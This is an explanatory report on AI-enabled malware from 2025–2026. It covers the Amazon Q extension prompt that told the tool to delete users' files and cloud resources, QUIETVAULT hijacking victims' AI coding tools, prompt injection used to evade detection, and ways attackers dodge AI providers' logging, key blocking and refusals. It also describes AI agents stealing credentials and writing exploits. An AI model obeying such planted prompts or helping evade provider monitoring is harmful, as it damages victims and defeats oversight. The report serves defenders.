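On 23 July 2025, about a month before the Nx compromise, news broke that another attacker had put malicious code into the Amazon Q extension for Visual Studio Code. According to Wiz, the code tried to start Amazon Q's command-line tool without permission checks and gave it a prompt to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

The attempt failed. Wiz notes that the attacker got the command wrong, and AWS reported that it hadn't run successfully in customers' environments.

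Both attackers began by abusing GitHub's automated workflows and hiding their code in software that developers trusted. The Amazon Q attacker also used a previously unknown technique against CodeBuild, an AWS service for building software, and tried to avoid detection by keeping the code from running in test environments.

The Amazon Q prompt told the AI to do the damage itself, so the harm was obvious from the request and the whole attack depended on one command. QUIETVAULT asked the AI only for a list of files and could use any of three AI tools. It stole tokens with ordinary code, whether or not the AI step worked. The resemblance between the two attacks doesn't show that the same people were responsible or that the Nx attacker copied the earlier attempt.

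### Whose model the malware uses

| Model | Examples | Who pays | Who holds the logs | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote service, reached with the attacker's or a stolen key | PROMPTFLUX, PROMPTSTEAL | The key's owner | The AI service | The service or the key's owner |
| Model run locally | PROMPTLOCK | Whoever supplies the computer | No outside AI company | Whoever controls the computer |
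| Victim's own tool and account | QUIETVAULT, Amazon Q compromise | The victim | The AI service, under the victim's name | The victim, the victim's employer or the service |

A remote service is easy to use but leaves the attacker exposed. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX, and Wiz points out that a key embedded in malware can help defenders detect it. If the key is stolen, its owner pays for the attacker's use. GTIG thinks PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen Hugging Face tokens, and in February 2026 it described a thriving black market in stolen AI keys. The AI service keys that QUIETVAULT collected could have been sold there.

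Attackers have since found ways to keep using AI models after a key is blocked. PROMPTSPY is an Android backdoor, a program that gives an attacker hidden access to a phone. According to GTIG's May 2026 report, its operators can replace its Gemini keys while it runs, so blocking one key stops it only until they send another. The report also describes groups linked to China using software that pools many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts.

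Malware that runs a local model doesn't need an AI company's service. Wiz notes that PROMPTLOCK's model would have avoided the logging and control that a remote service allows, and that PROMPTLOCK's makers could have tuned the model to get round refusals. But a capable model needs a powerful computer, which many victims don't have. One group may have solved this by using other people's clouds. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that UNC6508, a group linked to China, is suspected of breaking into cloud environments to run an openly available model there. The cloud's owner would pay for the computing, and no AI company could monitor the prompts, though the owner could still notice the extra load and shut the model down.

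QUIETVAULT used its victims' own AI tools, so the attacker didn't need to buy or steal an AI key or hide one in the code, and AI companies had no single account to close. The prompts came from hundreds of ordinary customers, who would have been punished for the attack if their accounts had been suspended. An AI company could still have searched its logs for the attacker's fixed wording and blocked prompts that contained it. Wiz expects the services could have intervened if the campaign had lasted.

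Using victims' own AI tools made QUIETVAULT less reliable. An attacker with their own API key can choose the model and test the prompt on it beforehand, but QUIETVAULT had to work with whatever each developer had installed.

### Whether this was a new phase

GTIG described its findings as "a new operational phase of AI abuse", with tools that change their behaviour while running, though it also called such malware nascent. Joyce, Google's head of threat intelligence, was more cautious in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools* and described attackers as "experimenting with" deploying it. The technology news site Ars Technica and other critics responded that the samples were weak and easy to detect.

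GTIG's claim fits PROMPTSTEAL best. A state-backed group used it against real targets and kept developing it. Later samples disguised their code and contacted the attackers' server differently. But its behaviour could change only a little, because the prompts were fixed and the model wrote commands for the same two jobs each time. QUIETVAULT was also operational, but it used the AI only to get a list of files. PROMPTFLUX came closest to malware that transforms itself, but it wasn't ready for use in attacks.

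The critics are right that PROMPTFLUX was weak and that PROMPTLOCK was a research project, but their description is too broad to fit QUIETVAULT. Its AI step produced little, but its ordinary code stole working secrets from many victims before npm removed the malicious releases. PROMPTSTEAL is harder to judge because GTIG's account gives no figures for what the malware stole.

Later samples further supported the critics. SecuriTricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026) summarises a study by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. One of the two programs studied was a data stealer whose connection to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't work, which the summary calls "AI theater". The other used an LLM to judge whether a machine was safe to infect before releasing its payload.

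### Whether ordinary code would have worked better

Wiz made the more specific criticism that the attackers could have generated the code in advance and packaged it with the malware. They could then have tested it, and running it would not have risked a refusal or left a record with an AI company. This argument is convincing for PROMPTSTEAL, because gathering system details and copying documents takes only a few standard commands. It is also convincing for QUIETVAULT, because a conventional search would also have run on machines without an AI tool.

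The argument is weaker when malware has to interpret something its author can't foresee. PROMPTLOCK's model examined the victim's files, made decisions based on them and wrote a personalised ransom note. PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen, and Gemini returns the positions to tap or swipe. Screens vary between phones and apps, so a fixed list of taps would often fail. Early reports said that PROMPTSPY used Gemini to keep itself running, but GTIG believes its developers designed it for many tasks, because they supply the goal separately from the main prompt.

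Wiz also accepted that AI might help malware avoid detection. Security products may have no signature for generated code, which can differ on every run, and they may treat an AI tool that the user installed as safe. Analysts who run malware on a test machine would miss the AI step unless the machine had an AI tool. But Wiz guessed that the attackers used AI mainly for its novelty.

QUIETVAULT probably gained little cover from its AI step, because the token theft that followed was still visible to StepSecurity's monitoring.

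HONESTCUE is a better example of AI used for evasion. GTIG first saw it in September 2025 and described it in February 2026. It requests source code from Gemini, then compiles and runs that code in memory to download and start another piece of malware. The generated code therefore leaves no payload file on disk for antivirus software to scan. Its prompts look harmless out of context, as QUIETVAULT's later ones did.

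But HONESTCUE doesn't show that the technique works against real victims. GTIG thinks one person or a small group was developing it and had probably reached only the proof-of-concept stage. A single account uploaded the samples to VirusTotal, a site that checks files with many antivirus programs, possibly to see which versions those programs would catch.

### How many samples reach real computers

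In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42 tried to measure how much AI-related malware gets beyond researchers and test systems. Only 12 of the 405 samples appeared on customers' computers that ran Palo Alto's endpoint security product, which raised alerts for all 12. Most of the other samples were research code, files that companies used to test their defences, or ordinary malware with an AI brand in its name.

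These figures support the view that public collections make the threat look larger than it is, but they are of little use for assessing QUIETVAULT. The data from customers' computers cover December 2024 to June 2025, ending two months before the Nx compromise. None of the five families in GTIG's November report is among the 12 samples.

The 12 samples also seem to use AI differently. Most were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that researchers believe an LLM partly wrote. Unit 42 counts seven versions in its text but eight in its list of files. The most widespread sample, an installer for a fake recipe app, reached more than 50 organisations. Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the 12 as calling a model while running. Its conclusion that AI changes how attackers write malware but not how the malware executes therefore can't be extended to PROMPTSTEAL or QUIETVAULT, which did call models while running.

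Other evidence from the first half of 2026 suggests that conventional methods still mattered most. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) found that attackers repeatedly used familiar techniques for phishing and malware delivery. It also found that supply-chain attackers were targeting developers' systems, including AI tools.

### Attacks on AI coding tools in 2026

The tampered Trivy extension of February 2026 closely followed QUIETVAULT's method. Other attackers have planted harmful material where an AI tool will find it later. Also in February, researchers reported malicious add-ons with hidden code for the AI agent OpenClaw. GTIG warned that such add-ons could steal local data because OpenClaw has extensive access to the user's system.

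DUSTMAKER, a credential stealer used since April 2026, has more in common with QUIETVAULT. It is also written in JavaScript, and its operators, the criminal group TeamPCP, also attack through npm and other sources of open-source software. According to *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026), DUSTMAKER takes tokens from the memory of machines that run GitHub's automated jobs. TeamPCP can then publish tampered packages that pass automated trust checks.

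DUSTMAKER also adds or changes files in the hidden project folders that AI coding assistants use. Coker reports that this helps it blend in with a developer's normal files, but does not report that it makes the assistants search for secrets, as QUIETVAULT did. GTIG told The Hacker News that DUSTMAKER uses prompt injection, text that an AI system may mistake for instructions, to avoid detection. FRUITSHELL's prompts were also meant to avoid detection.

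Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) describes flaws in Claude Code, since fixed, that let an attacker plant project settings that ran commands before the developer could read them, or redirected traffic so that the attacker could capture the developer's AI key. The attacker didn't need to start the AI tool, because the developer did so by opening the project.

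### AI agents that attackers run themselves

As of February 2026, GTIG had not seen state-backed groups use AI to achieve breakthrough capabilities. Its later reports describe much more capable attacks, but the attackers mostly ran the AI themselves instead of having malware call it from a victim's machine.

GTIG's September report describes an attacker who stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used an AI coding chatbot with a prompt and written instructions to build a group of AI agents. These agents scanned for targets and collected credentials, and they fixed technical problems and changed internet addresses without a human operator. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach,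 Google Warns* identifies the attacker as TeamPCP, while SiliconANGLE and Coker describe the attacker only as financially motivated.

Unlike QUIETVAULT's script, the agents could respond to errors. If Claude refused or Gemini searched an empty folder, the script moved on. The September report also covers Recon, which GTIG found on an attacker's server. Recon is an automated framework for reconnaissance and for managing stolen credentials. According to Coker, its dashboard was built to manage more than 23,800 stolen secrets, about ten times as many as GitGuardian found in QUIETVAULT's uploads.

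By November, Google had found what it believes was the first cyberattack that AI carried out from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google calls exploit_agent. The system compares widely used software before and after a security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, then writes an exploit and runs it. Data on the attackers' server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites.

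The system used both leading AI models and locally hosted ones, so closing the attackers' accounts with an AI company might not have stopped it. But it favoured speed over stealth. Otto reports that such tools leave conspicuous forensic traces, which give defenders a chance to detect an intrusion they were too slow to prevent.
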